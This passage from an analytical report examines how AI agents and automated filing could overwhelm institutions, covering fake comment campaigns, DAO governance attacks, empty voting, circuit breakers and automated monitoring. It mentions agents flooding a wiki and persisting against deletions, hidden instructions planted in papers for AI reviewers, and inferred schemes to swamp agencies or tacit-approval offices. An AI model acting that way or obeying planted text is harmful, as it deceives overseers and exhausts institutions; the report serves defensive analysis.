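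The board had other reasons to vote no. Manufacturers would probably have passed the fee on to people who bought gas heaters, so members could object to the cost regardless of the emails. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write, testify in person and pass local resolutions against the rules. Most board members are themselves local elected officials, who may well care more about a mayor they know than about several thousand form letters. Takemura reports that SoCalGas and its allies also spread misleading information about the rules. Any mayors who believed it were misinformed, but they sincerely opposed the rules.

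Any of these things could have decided a vote as close as seven to five. The strongest evidence that the emails decided it would be a member saying so or records of the members' private discussions, but the published accounts include neither. Members might not know how much a full inbox affected them.

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote, some time after the board's March 2026 meeting. At that meeting, Nastri said the agency was considering checking the comments more aggressively and setting up a secure website for submitting them. An investigator who could demand CiviClick's records of who had agreed to what would probably learn more than the agency could by writing to more residents.

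The board had sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them. It could still adopt them, but during the delay households keep installing gas heaters, which usually last for many years.

### Fake comments before modern AI

An earlier campaign shows that public comments can be faked on a large scale without language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

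Both sides submitted fake comments. Contractors for a campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million against it under invented names. The Commission repealed the rule by three votes to two, along party lines, as its chairman had proposed before most of the comments arrived. The fakes probably had little effect on the result, but they made it almost impossible to tell from the comments what the public thought.

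Language models would make such a campaign harder to detect. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% of the comments in 2017 were unique, and repeated text helps investigators see that thousands of comments have the same source. A model can word each comment differently and add plausible personal details for very little money. The comments would still use people's names without their consent, so asking those people remains a good test if enough of them answer.

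### Comparing the cases

Autonomous agents acted on a working institution only at DseWiki and the other sites they wrote to. The other cases are evidence about skill and the effects of volume.

| Case | Who directed the software | What gave it an advantage | What the institution lost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated thefts, 2025–26 | Researchers | Skill with code and low cost | Nothing, since the thefts were simulated | Whether agents can win a vote that people resist |
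| DseWiki, 2026 | OpenAI set the tasks, but apparently nobody told the agents to use the wiki | Volume, then persistence | Many evenings of the moderator's time, and open editing | Whether OpenAI's staff ended it, and when they knew |
| South Coast, 2025 | A consultant, through CiviClick | Volume | Confidence in its comments, and perhaps the rules | Whether AI wrote the emails, how many people consented, and whether the emails changed the vote |
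| US communications regulator, 2017 | Industry contractors and a student | Volume | A usable record of public opinion | Whether the comments had any effect |

Fast reactions mattered little. The South Coast board gave the public months to comment, and an email written in a second counted no more than one written in an hour. The agents at DseWiki responded quickly to deletions, but the moderator was already falling behind by 300 pages a day. More time would not have helped either institution unless it also had more readers or fewer submissions.

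The person behind the South Coast emails had a clear political aim and may have used nothing more advanced than a mailing tool. The agents at DseWiki could write, coordinate and adapt without supervision, but had no goal concerning the institution they were filling with messages. Someone could give similar agents a political aim. OpenAI had a reason to stop its agents once it found them on the wiki, but a campaign's sponsor would want to keep them running until the vote.

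## Which on-chain safeguards carry over to human institutions?

Human institutions rarely carry out decisions automatically, can usually reverse them, and can punish people who cheat. If BonkDAO had been a charity with a bank account, the vote to give away its treasury would have produced only a resolution. A treasurer could have refused to sign the payment, a bank could have held the transfer, and a court could have ordered the recipient to return the money.

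Officials in human institutions can also use discretion. In 2015 an Italian senator, Roberto Calderoli, used software to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The president of the Senate refused to put them to a vote, and the Senate passed the reform the next month.

Rohde (2026) argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that accountability after the event fails once software makes judgements faster than people can follow, because a later investigation can't undo the harm. The essay includes no data, but its argument fits a DAO whose treasury disappears in one transaction. It fits a planning office less well, because an agent can file a building application in a second but the builders still need months, during which a court can stop them.

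Human institutions also have weaknesses that DAOs lack. Officials often have to answer every applicant, whereas DAO members may ignore any proposal. A DAO can also limit open proposals to three at a time, but a benefits office can't turn claimants away once it reaches a set number. Frontline staff can read only so many files a week, however many arrive. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has asked the public for input on how these staff decide applications for benefits, loans, grants and licences (ACUS, 2026).

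Human institutions' records are also harder to search. Anyone could see from the blockchain that Term's depositors had not voted for a year, while a residents' association may keep its minutes in a filing cabinet. This partly protects small institutions from distant attackers, but it hides patterns from the people who might defend them.

### Notice periods and comment periods

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires a company to give its shareholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting. Federal agencies usually take much longer to make a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they publish a proposal, invite comments (often for 30 or 60 days), and then publish a final version. Most rules can't take effect until at least 30 days after that, a delay that works like a timelock.

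These comment periods are designed for people who need weeks to read a proposal, find allies and write. An agent can do this in minutes, but it gains little by finishing early and may even benefit from waiting. Someone who submits new data an hour before the deadline leaves opponents no time to answer, much as BonkDAO's attacker voted too late for anyone to respond. The Federal Communications Commission reduces this problem by holding a second comment round for replies.

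Most human institutions give people more time than DAOs do to notice a threat, decide how to respond and act. But a longer comment period also gives agents more time to write comments.

The delay must also bind the people who might want to avoid it. The Act lets agencies skip notice and comment in some cases, for instance when they have good cause to act quickly. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and bypassed notice and comment for 182 of them, or about 30%. The count doesn't show how many of these were improper, since the Act allows exceptions, but it does show that an agency can often avoid the delay, much as Term's attacker set a timelock to zero. Unlike Term's depositors, people harmed by a rushed rule can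 ask a court to strike it down.

Notice periods therefore carry over well as a protection against surprise. They offer little protection against volume.

### Comments are not votes

A more basic difference between federal rulemaking and a DAO vote is that the agency doesn't have to do what most commenters want. It must consider the public's feedback and respond to significant comments, according to *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), a guide from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, add in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the number of comments it received.

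If 20,000 people send an agency the same letter saying that a rule would cost too much, the agency can answer them all in one paragraph. But if one engineer shows that the agency left the price of installation out of its estimate, that letter may need its own answer. Levin, in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's Forum, explains how the duty to respond to comments developed. For decades, courts treated a failure to respond as evidence that a rule was arbitrary. Then, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as a procedural duty in itself.

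This makes a Sybil attack much less useful, because a thousand invented commenters making one argument have the same legal effect as one real commenter making it. Genuine mass campaigns also have little legal effect for the same reason. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research that found a huge gap between individuals, who tended to send mass comments with little new information, and well-resourced interest groups. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a group that monitors environmental agencies, notes that industry and large environmental organisations often write extensive comments because they can challenge the rule in court.

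The duty to answer arguments still leaves the staff's time exposed, since somebody has to find the engineer's letter among the 20,000. Marcum and Paine counted published comments on Regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use:

| Period | Published comments a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | About 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | About 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million |

Agencies did not open more consultations to match. A small number of proposals attract very large campaigns, and this is happening more often. Most of the growth came before language models were in wide use, so it is poor evidence about AI, but it shows how much agencies already had to read. Corcoran (2023), in a New York University law journal, writes that mass campaigns can easily overwhelm an agency's resources and that federal agencies have no consistent policy for screening comments. Agencies can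 at least identify form letters easily, and the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one copy to represent thousands.

People who do count comments are also exposed. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management consultation, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal for which the agency had posted about 165,000.

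No agency had to change a rule because of these inflated totals. But reporters used them to measure public interest, and politicians may have seen them in the news. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question in September but did not correct the old totals. An aircraft maintenance order still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted.

Elected officials are especially likely to care how many messages they receive because they depend on votes. The federal Act doesn't apply to California's South Coast board, and even where it does apply, officials who must answer arguments can still notice the number of messages.

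### When every filing deserves an answer

Agents could better exploit the duty to respond by writing good comments. This is an inference from how the procedure works, not from a known attack.

The duty is manageable partly because substantial comments are expensive. A company might pay lawyers and economists for weeks to write one. An agent could write thousands, each citing different real studies and raising a different objection, so software that groups identical letters would no longer help. Five officials who can each assess four substantial comments a day would need 20 working days for 400 comments and 250, about a year, for 5,000.

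The agency could sort comments by argument, and a rule may have only a few dozen serious objections. But officials have to recognise each one to avoid a legal challenge. If they have a 1% chance of overlooking any given objection, they have a 39% chance of overlooking at least one of 50, and a 99% chance of overlooking at least one of 500. A court would overturn the rule only if the overlooked objection was significant, but an opponent could choose the strongest one to take to court.

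Agencies can use AI to help them read, but they can't hand the whole duty over to it. A post on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says that automating menial work could give officials more time for substance, but warns that an agency might then follow the procedure while missing its purpose. Another post on the blog discusses a plan to give a human 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal for deregulation. It argues that an agency that simply approved the model's choice would abandon its duty to deliberate and explain.

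A flood of good comments would mainly cause delay, which favours whoever prefers the existing rules. This obstruction becomes capture only if the people behind it can control what the agency eventually decides. An environmental group could delay a repeal this way, and an industry could delay a new pollution limit.

Other institutions may be more exposed than rulemakers, who can answer many people in one document. Officials have to search for the records sought in each freedom of information request, judges have to decide each case, and tax offices have to answer each appeal. The risk is greatest where filing is free, each filing needs its own answer, and staff can't easily tell a serious filing from a decoy.

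### Record dates and borrowed shares

Companies use a snapshot much as DAOs do. The board sets a record date, and whoever holds shares at the end of that day may vote at the meeting, usually about a month later. This rule assumes that ownership changes slowly enough that the people who held shares on the record date will mostly still own them at the vote.

Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, showed how investors get around this through "empty voting", which means casting votes that substantially exceed their economic stake. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners held about 1% of British Land, a property company it wanted to break up. It borrowed almost 42 million shares just before the record date and voted more than 9% of the company's shares. Hermes, a fund manager known for promoting good corporate governance, had lent some of them without knowing how Laxey would use them, and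 later apologised.

Borrowing shares was cheap. Hu and Black cite a typical cost of 0.15% a year, so borrowing $100 million of shares for a week would cost about $2,900, although the borrower also has to provide collateral. B.Protocol's flash loan at MakerDAO used the same idea, but faster.

An empty voter may even profit when the company loses. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned 7 million shares in King Pharmaceuticals and stood to make $28 million if Mylan Laboratories bought King. Mylan's own shareholders had to approve the purchase, so Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan and used derivatives to offset its gains and losses on those shares. Perry could then vote for the deal without losing money on its Mylan shares if Mylan overpaid. Mylan eventually abandoned the purchase because of accounting problems at King.

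In Hong Kong in 2006, votes representing 2.7% of Henderson Investment's shares blocked a buyout that most minority shareholders wanted. The share price fell 17% the next day. Hu and Black, relying on press reports, think one or more hedge funds borrowed shares, voted against the buyout and then sold the shares to profit from the fall.

To vote, a buyer needs to hold shares only on the record date, and can sell them weeks before the election. Hu and Black say the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel overlooked this when they argued that someone who buys shares the day before an election and sells them the day after bears the consequences of the result.

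An agent could watch thousands of companies for a close vote, an approaching record date and shares that are cheap to borrow. Borrowing shares to swing the vote would be harder than on a blockchain, because stock markets have no equivalent of an anonymous loan without collateral, and a broker usually knows who its client is. A lender can also recall its shares before the record date if it knows in time that the vote will matter.

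Hu and Black recommended better disclosure first, and also discussed limits on share lending. Many listed French companies instead reward longer ownership by giving double votes to registered shares that the same person has held for at least two years, which resembles Curve's system of extra votes for long locks. A record date works like a DAO's snapshot and has the same weakness, since it excludes people who buy shares later but doesn't identify who will bear the consequences of the vote.

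### A disclosure deadline for faster buyers

The attackers at Moonwell and Neutron bought control before other members knew what was happening. US law makes this harder in a listed company. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of its voting shares has to report it publicly, and those who may want to influence control have to file the most detailed form. Managers and other investors can then see that a bid for control may be coming.

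In 1968, Congress set a ten-day deadline for reporting beneficial ownership. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, shortened it to five business days in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), citing advances in technology and changes in financial markets. The SEC also required filings in a format that software can read, and replaced a duty to report material changes "promptly" with a deadline of two business days.

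The change was smaller than it sounds, because five business days usually span seven calendar days. An automated buyer can acquire a lot of shares in a week. Some commenters wanted same-day reports. One proposed a one-day deadline and a ban on further purchases until two business days after the report.

That ban, which the SEC did not adopt, would have dealt with speed more directly. With only a deadline, a faster buyer can acquire more shares before anyone finds out. If buyers had to stop at 5% until they had reported, buying faster would not get them past 5% before disclosure.

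Opponents of a shorter deadline argued that it would protect bad managers. An investor who plans to improve a company needs to buy enough shares at the old price to make the effort worthwhile, and disclosure tends to raise the price. Supporters replied that many successful campaigns involved less than 5% of the shares, and that investors had run effective campaigns in Australia, where the deadline is two business days.

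A shorter disclosure deadline also does nothing about stakes that the rule doesn't cover. In 2001 Perry told the market that it no longer held 5% of Rubicon, a New Zealand company. It had sold its shares to two banks under contracts that left it with the gains and losses. A year later it bought the shares back, just in time to vote 16% of the company. A New Zealand appeal court ruled that Perry had not been required to disclose the arrangement.

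The SEC's change shows that an institution can adapt its procedures to faster participants, but that doing so can take years. In 2010, Congress gave the SEC power to shorten the deadline, but the SEC didn't use it until 2023. The US judiciary is struggling to adapt too. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that it was close to shelving a project to write rules for AI, amid disagreements over how to define AI and how much work the rules would create for lawyers.

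### Voter rolls, legal standing and signatures

An election office checks each voter against a register, and voting twice is a crime. Online proof-of-personhood systems try to provide similar protection without a register. Agents do little to weaken the election safeguards while people vote in person or on paper, though they can still try to influence how people vote. Ballot-measure petitions have some of the same protection, because officials can compare the signatures with the register.

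Courts usually care more about whether a claimant has a stake than about how many people the claimant represents. In US federal courts, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct has injured them or soon will. This requirement, called standing, prevents an agent from suing in its own name just because it opposes a decision. But the agent could search public records for people who have standing and draft their claims. That might help people who can't afford a lawyer, while giving the court far more cases.

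Public comments rarely have either protection. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes planning experts who suggest asking commenters for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly if the proposal is for a bike lane. An agent can answer these questions as easily as a resident can. Stricter checks would stop more false comments but would also discourage more real people from commenting.

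A California bill, SB 1159, would instead let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments and exclude AI systems from the legal meaning of "member of the public" in laws on open meetings and records. This would settle whether an agent has a right to be heard, but officials would still have to identify which comments AI had generated. They would also have to decide what to do when a resident with a genuine objection asks an assistant to write it up.

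Identity checks can't limit the number of submissions when one real person directs the software. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes a person's objection to housing projects and sends it to every project under review. Each objection comes from a verifiable person. A council could reasonably give a standard objection little weight, but an agent could research each site and write an objection specific to it.

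Identity safeguards carry over well to elections, where each person gets one vote. They are much less useful in open consultations, where one person may raise any number of points.

### Courts, presidents and second chambers

Human institutions separate the power to decide from the power to block, as ENS did with its security council. A court can strike down an unlawful rule, a president can veto a bill, and a second chamber can reject or delay one. In the US, as at Arbitrum, someone who wins one election can't take over every check at once, because voters elect only a third of the Senate every two years and federal judges serve for life.

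Courts also have powers that an on-chain guardian like ENS's council lacks. A court can suspend a rule while it considers the case, annul it a year later or order someone to repay money. A slow veto is much more useful when it can still reverse the decision, but some effects, such as the demolition of a historic building, can't be reversed.

These checks assume that decisions arrive slowly enough for someone to examine each one. Congress sends a president at most a few hundred bills in two years, few enough for the president's staff to read. Agents could help legislators write more bills, but the bills would still have to pass both chambers. Courts have less control over their workload. If agents doubled the number of cases and the number of judges stayed the same, unlawful decisions would stay in force longer while people waited for a hearing.

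The veto is probably the on-chain safeguard with the strongest human equivalent, which is a court's power to block a decision. But a judge can act only if somebody brings a case, so a decision can go unchallenged if nobody notices it, especially where the people harmed can't afford a lawyer.

### Fees, petitions and security for costs

DAOs limit proposals by requiring tokens or a deposit. Courts similarly charge filing fees, and election laws require signatures to put a measure on the ballot. English courts can also order some claimants to provide security for costs, money that the defendant can claim if the lawsuit fails. This resembles a bond, but the court doesn't have to find that the lawsuit was abusive.

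Most institutions also rely on an unwritten threshold for participation, the effort of writing something. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who introduced SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public engagement has always required some effort and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. Officials can no longer assume that someone who sends a long letter cared enough to spend an evening writing it.

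Fees still work because agents have to pay them too. At about $400 each, 5,000 lawsuits in US federal court would cost $2 million in filing fees, while 5,000 comments on a proposed rule would cost nothing to file. But charging for comments would exclude some of the people the agency most needs to hear from. Courts deal with this problem by waiving fees for people who can't afford them, but someone then has to read the waiver applications.

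Company law offers a more careful design. Under an SEC rule, shareholders who want to put a proposal on a US company's ballot must have held $2,000 of shares for three years, or a larger amount for a shorter time. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and companies can leave out repeats of proposals that recently won very little support. The rule thus limits proposals from people who have just bought shares, the number of proposals each person can submit, and repeated attempts to pass unpopular ones. The SEC (2026) has proposed rescinding it. There may be other reasons to do so, but a company without an equivalent would lose protections that many DAOs could use.

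Thresholds that require a payment for each filing carry over well, but those that depend on effort carry over badly. Paid thresholds work best in companies and courts, which can charge for access more easily than public consultations can.

### When silence means yes

Some human institutions have rules like Term's opt-out vote. The consequences depend on who has to object and whether anyone can undo the result.

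A defendant in US federal court usually has 21 days to answer a lawsuit after receiving the legal papers. If the defendant doesn't answer, the claimant can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. Debt collectors already win many cases in American state courts this way. An agent could prepare thousands of claims against people who are unlikely to reply, and some of those claims could be false. The claimant must deliver the papers properly, and a court can set aside a default judgment for a good reason, but only if the defendant finds out about it and asks.

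Merger rules put the burden of objecting on a regulator instead. Companies planning a large merger in the United States generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If the government doesn't ask for more information or go to court, they may complete the deal. Letting deals proceed by default is fairly safe here because the companies need a real merger and must pay a fee of at least $30,000, so nobody can cheaply flood the regulator with decoy filings. The government can also sue later to break up the merged company.

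The US Constitution treats a president's silence in a similar way. A bill becomes law if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Only Congress can send the president a bill, and the president has a large staff to read it.

Permits are more exposed, because some are approved by default when an agency misses its deadline. Californian law does this for some development applications. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 has a similar rule, known as tacit approval, for many of the authorisations that businesses need. The directive allows governments to make exceptions for important public interests, and an authority may extend the deadline once when an application is complex.

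Tacit approval is meant to protect applicants from slow officials. It assumes that an office that misses a deadline has been inefficient, but agents could cause the delay by filing complete applications faster than the office can read them. This too is an inference. Suppose an office can decide 30 applications a week and has eight weeks for each. If 1,000 arrived on the same day, it could decide 240 in time, and the other 760 would take effect unread. Extending every deadline by eight weeks would still leave 520 unread. An applicant could hide one harmful application among 999 harmless ones.

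A fee for each application would make mass filing expensive, and the authority could later revoke a permit it should have refused. The law could also treat silence as a refusal. Under English planning law, an applicant who hears nothing by the deadline can appeal as if the council had refused permission. This prevents unread applications from taking effect, but it moves work to the appeal office and makes honest applicants wait.

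Treating silence as consent is safest when few people can file, a paid official must read each filing, and someone can reverse the outcome. Term had none of these protections. A licensing office has the paid official, but applications that cost little to file can use up that official's time.

### Which safeguards hold up?

The table compares the safeguards. Its entries about agents are mostly inferences, because agents have so far tested few of these rules.

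| Safeguard and its human form | What it assumes about speed | What an agent changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: notice of meetings, comment periods | People need days or weeks to respond | It can submit far more in the same period | Strong against surprise, weak against volume |
| Snapshot: record date | Ownership changes slowly | It can search for close votes and cheap shares to borrow | Keeps out latecomers but allows empty voting |
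| Disclosure of large shareholdings | Buyers need days to build a stake | It can buy more before the deadline | Useful, but stronger with a pause in buying |
| Identity: voter rolls, standing, signatures | One person can make only a few submissions | It can write many submissions for one real person | Strong for elections, weak for open comments |
| Veto: courts, presidents, second chambers | Decisions arrive slowly enough to examine | It can increase the number of disputes | Strong, because courts can also reverse decisions |
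| Threshold or bond: fees, petitions, security for costs | Preparing a filing takes effort | It removes most of the effort but not the fee | Strong where each filing costs money |
| Opt-out: default judgments, tacit approval | The person who must object has time to read | It can send more than that person can read | Unsafe where filing is cheap and reversal is difficult |

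## Should institutions slow agents down or use agents of their own?

When agents can file more than an institution's staff can read, the institution can try to slow them down by keeping or adding delays, fees and rules that require a person to take part. Supporters of automation reply that only software can keep up with the agents. A third group thinks the outcome depends mostly on an institution's ability to change how it works.

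### What stock markets did about speed

Stock markets had participants far faster than people long before DAOs did. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 contracts used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

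By 2:45 p.m. many buyers had withdrawn. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place (IFM, 2011). Buyers then returned and the price rose, even though the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

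CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the five-second pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but US regulators reached a similar view. Their report, excerpted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), says a pause can give people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. An official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

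In June 2010, regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved sharply within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades in a share after a large, sudden price move. Trading can also stop across the whole market. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, it stops for 15 minutes after a market fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20%.

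A timelock delays every decision, whereas these pauses start only when something unusual happens, so ordinary trades aren't delayed. A DAO can do something similar with OpenZeppelin's voting software, which has an option to extend a vote that reaches its quorum near the end. That would have given BonkDAO's members time to see the danger, though they would still have needed hundreds of billions more votes. A regulator could extend a consultation when important data arrives on the last day, but opponents of a rule could then send data late just to delay the rule.

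Markets have an easier task than most institutions because a program can detect a 7% fall in price, while no single number measures whether a building application is harmful.

### Making a millisecond worthless

Pauses deal with emergencies. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim propose changing everyday trading so that traders no longer profit from being slightly faster.

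Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for $10.00, and public news then makes it worth $10.05. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while many others rush to buy at the old price. Only the first message to arrive counts, so the firm usually loses to one of the others. It makes up for these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay.

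In the race for speed, one company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Cramton and colleagues also found that the typical mismatch between the prices of the E-Mini and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The profit available from each mismatch hardly changed, so faster traders were taking the money from slower ones.

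Under their proposal, the exchange would trade in batches:

1. For a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, it collects orders without revealing them or carrying them out.
2. It finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers are offering.
3. Everyone who trades gets that price. If three buyers bid $10.05, $10.03 and $10.02 for 100 shares each, and three sellers ask $10.00, $10.03 and $10.06, then 200 shares change hands at $10.03.
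4. It publishes the result and starts the next batch.

When an exchange trades in batches, a trader who reacts a millisecond sooner than the others gains only if the batch closes within that millisecond. With batches of 100 milliseconds, that happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise everyone who saw the news is in the same batch and has to compete on price. Investors would wait a fraction of a second longer, which many might not notice.

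Many public procedures already work in batches. Election officials count votes after the polls close, buyers open sealed tenders together, and a comment on a federal rule counts the same on the first day as on the last. Others are still first come, first served. For example, some offices release appointments online, where an agent could take every one within seconds. If the office collected requests for a day and then drew lots, speed would no longer help.

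Agents could still improve their odds in a lottery by submitting many entries. US employers enter foreign workers in an annual lottery for skilled-worker visas, and in 2023 more than half of the eligible entries were for people entered more than once. The following year the government gave each person one chance, however many employers had entered them. A lottery open to agents would also need to check identities to enforce such a limit.

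A DAO vote is also a batch, but its running total is usually public. Hiding the total until the end would make it harder for an attacker to buy just enough votes, but it would also prevent members from noticing a sudden surge.

A major advantage of friction is that no one has to recognise an agent or a harmful filing. Requiring people to appear in person limits mass filing more than a fee does, because one person can't attend 500 hearings at once. But this requirement is hardest on disabled people and those who can't leave work, while a company can pay someone to attend.

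### The case for automated defenders

Almeida and colleagues reject the belief, which they describe as common, that only algorithmic governance can match the speed and complexity of AI systems. Rohde comes close to holding that belief. He argues that oversight has to operate continuously while a system runs, and cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for the principle that a regulator needs at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates.

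Ashby's law concerns the variety of responses a regulator has, not their speed. The E-Mini pause is also evidence that a regulator need not be as complex as what it regulates, since the rule that stopped trading was far simpler than the algorithms it stopped. But the rule was automatic, and nobody could have made that decision by hand in time.

The number of decisions to watch is a better argument for automation. Reserve is a platform for bundles of crypto assets, and each bundle holds its own votes. According to Hypernative's *How Reserve Secures a DTF Ecosystem Built on Decentralized Control* (2026), ABC Labs, which develops Reserve, believes people could not continuously monitor hundreds or thousands of DAOs.

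On 4 February 2026 an attacker proposed replacing two of the main programs behind hyUSD, a Reserve token that had been dormant for more than a year. The replacement code was unverified, and nobody had discussed the change on the forum. If the proposal had passed, the attacker could have taken about $80,000 and all the governance tokens members had staked on hyUSD.

ABC Labs received an automatic alert in its work chat. Its staff checked the proposer's address and the new code, then warned members on Telegram. Members staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours. Unlike Term's depositors, ABC Labs' members could still add votes after the alert.

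Hypernative had a commercial reason to present this case favourably, but its account quotes Reserve's director of engineering, Patrick McKelvy, who says Reserve's earlier home-made monitor was too fragile to rely on. That monitor could report that a proposal existed but not what it would do. An engineer now reviews every alert.

Binance's intervention in August 2026 also combined software with people. Faridi reports that Binance's monitoring flagged the proposal without help from the project or an outside security company. Binance's staff told the project to gather votes and asked other exchanges to suspend deposits of the project's token to make it harder for a thief to sell. The members then voted the proposal down. The account comes from Binance, which has not named the project, so outsiders can't check how close the attack came to succeeding.

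Two months later an attacker broke into Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* estimated the impact at about $6.3 billion and said early evidence pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The attack did not involve a vote, but it shows that many small institutions relying on one defender could all lose their protection at once.

An alarm also needs a delay, so that people have time to act on it. Blockaid detected the attack on Token of Power as it happened, but Token of Power had no timelock, so Blockaid could only warn people afterwards.

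### Letting agents vote and read

Monitoring software only alerts people, but some proposals would have AI take part in the decision. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested in 2026 that each DAO member could have a personal agent that votes for them. The agent would infer the member's views from their writing and instructions, and ask them when it was unsure how they would want to vote on something important. Buterin objects that ordinary delegation leaves members without influence once they have chosen a delegate.

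Such agents could fix the low turnout that made many captures cheap. At Term, an agent could have registered the largest depositor's shares in advance, but it would also have had to notice that the proposal's text did not match its code.

Government agencies can use AI to sort submissions. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. This would save a lot of reading, but a regulator with a duty to answer significant comments must also find the one letter that points out a serious mistake, which is harder than finding common themes.

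### How automated reviewers can fail

Adding reviewers helps much less if they all use the same model. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 5% of harmful proposals. All five will miss about one harmful proposal in 3.2 million if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if their errors are identical. An attacker could also use the same model to test a proposal privately and rewrite it until it passes. Using models from different companies should help, but models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

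Submissions can also contain instructions meant for the reviewer. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. Buterin has warned that if an AI allocated funding, applicants would try to trick it into giving them all the money. He prefers an open market of competing models, with people checking a sample of their answers.

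Another defence is to examine what a proposal would do and ignore its description. Hypernative points out that BonkDAO's treasury sent almost everything it held to an account it had never paid before. A simple program can check for that, whatever the proposal's wording. Public comments are harder to protect because there is only the text to examine.

Even an accurate monitor can exhaust the people who answer its alarms. Suppose it screens 10,000 proposals, ten of them harmful, and catches nine of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. About 200 of its 209 alarms will be false. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed many cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

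An automated reviewer may also stop without anyone being told. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI launched in 2025, uses an AI model to write articles and decide whether to accept readers' suggested corrections. In the early months, the model typically decided within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined more than 34,000 pages and found that decisions had stopped around 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and readers could still submit more.

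The two researchers first wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple update about SpaceX's stock market listing, which also went unanswered. They then compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage and found no change to the text of any article. Junk submissions probably did not cause the stoppage, because 97% of submissions were factual corrections and the system had been accepting most of those. xAI gave no public explanation.

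Readers could not rely on the site's records either. DiResta and Robertson found that many suggestions once marked as accepted were now listed as rejected, even where the article seemed to include the change. A rewrite of the encyclopedia in March had apparently caused errors in the log.

Some regular contributors noticed the stoppage within weeks, but they couldn't tell whether it was temporary. The harm was limited because an unread suggestion to Grokipedia has no effect. In a permit office where silence means approval, the same fault would have approved all 13,002 submissions.

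Human reviewers stop working too, as they had at Synthetify. A stopped program is easy to detect if somebody checks. An institution could publish the age of its oldest unread submission and alert staff when the queue stops moving. ABC Labs had to run a second system to confirm that its first monitor was working.

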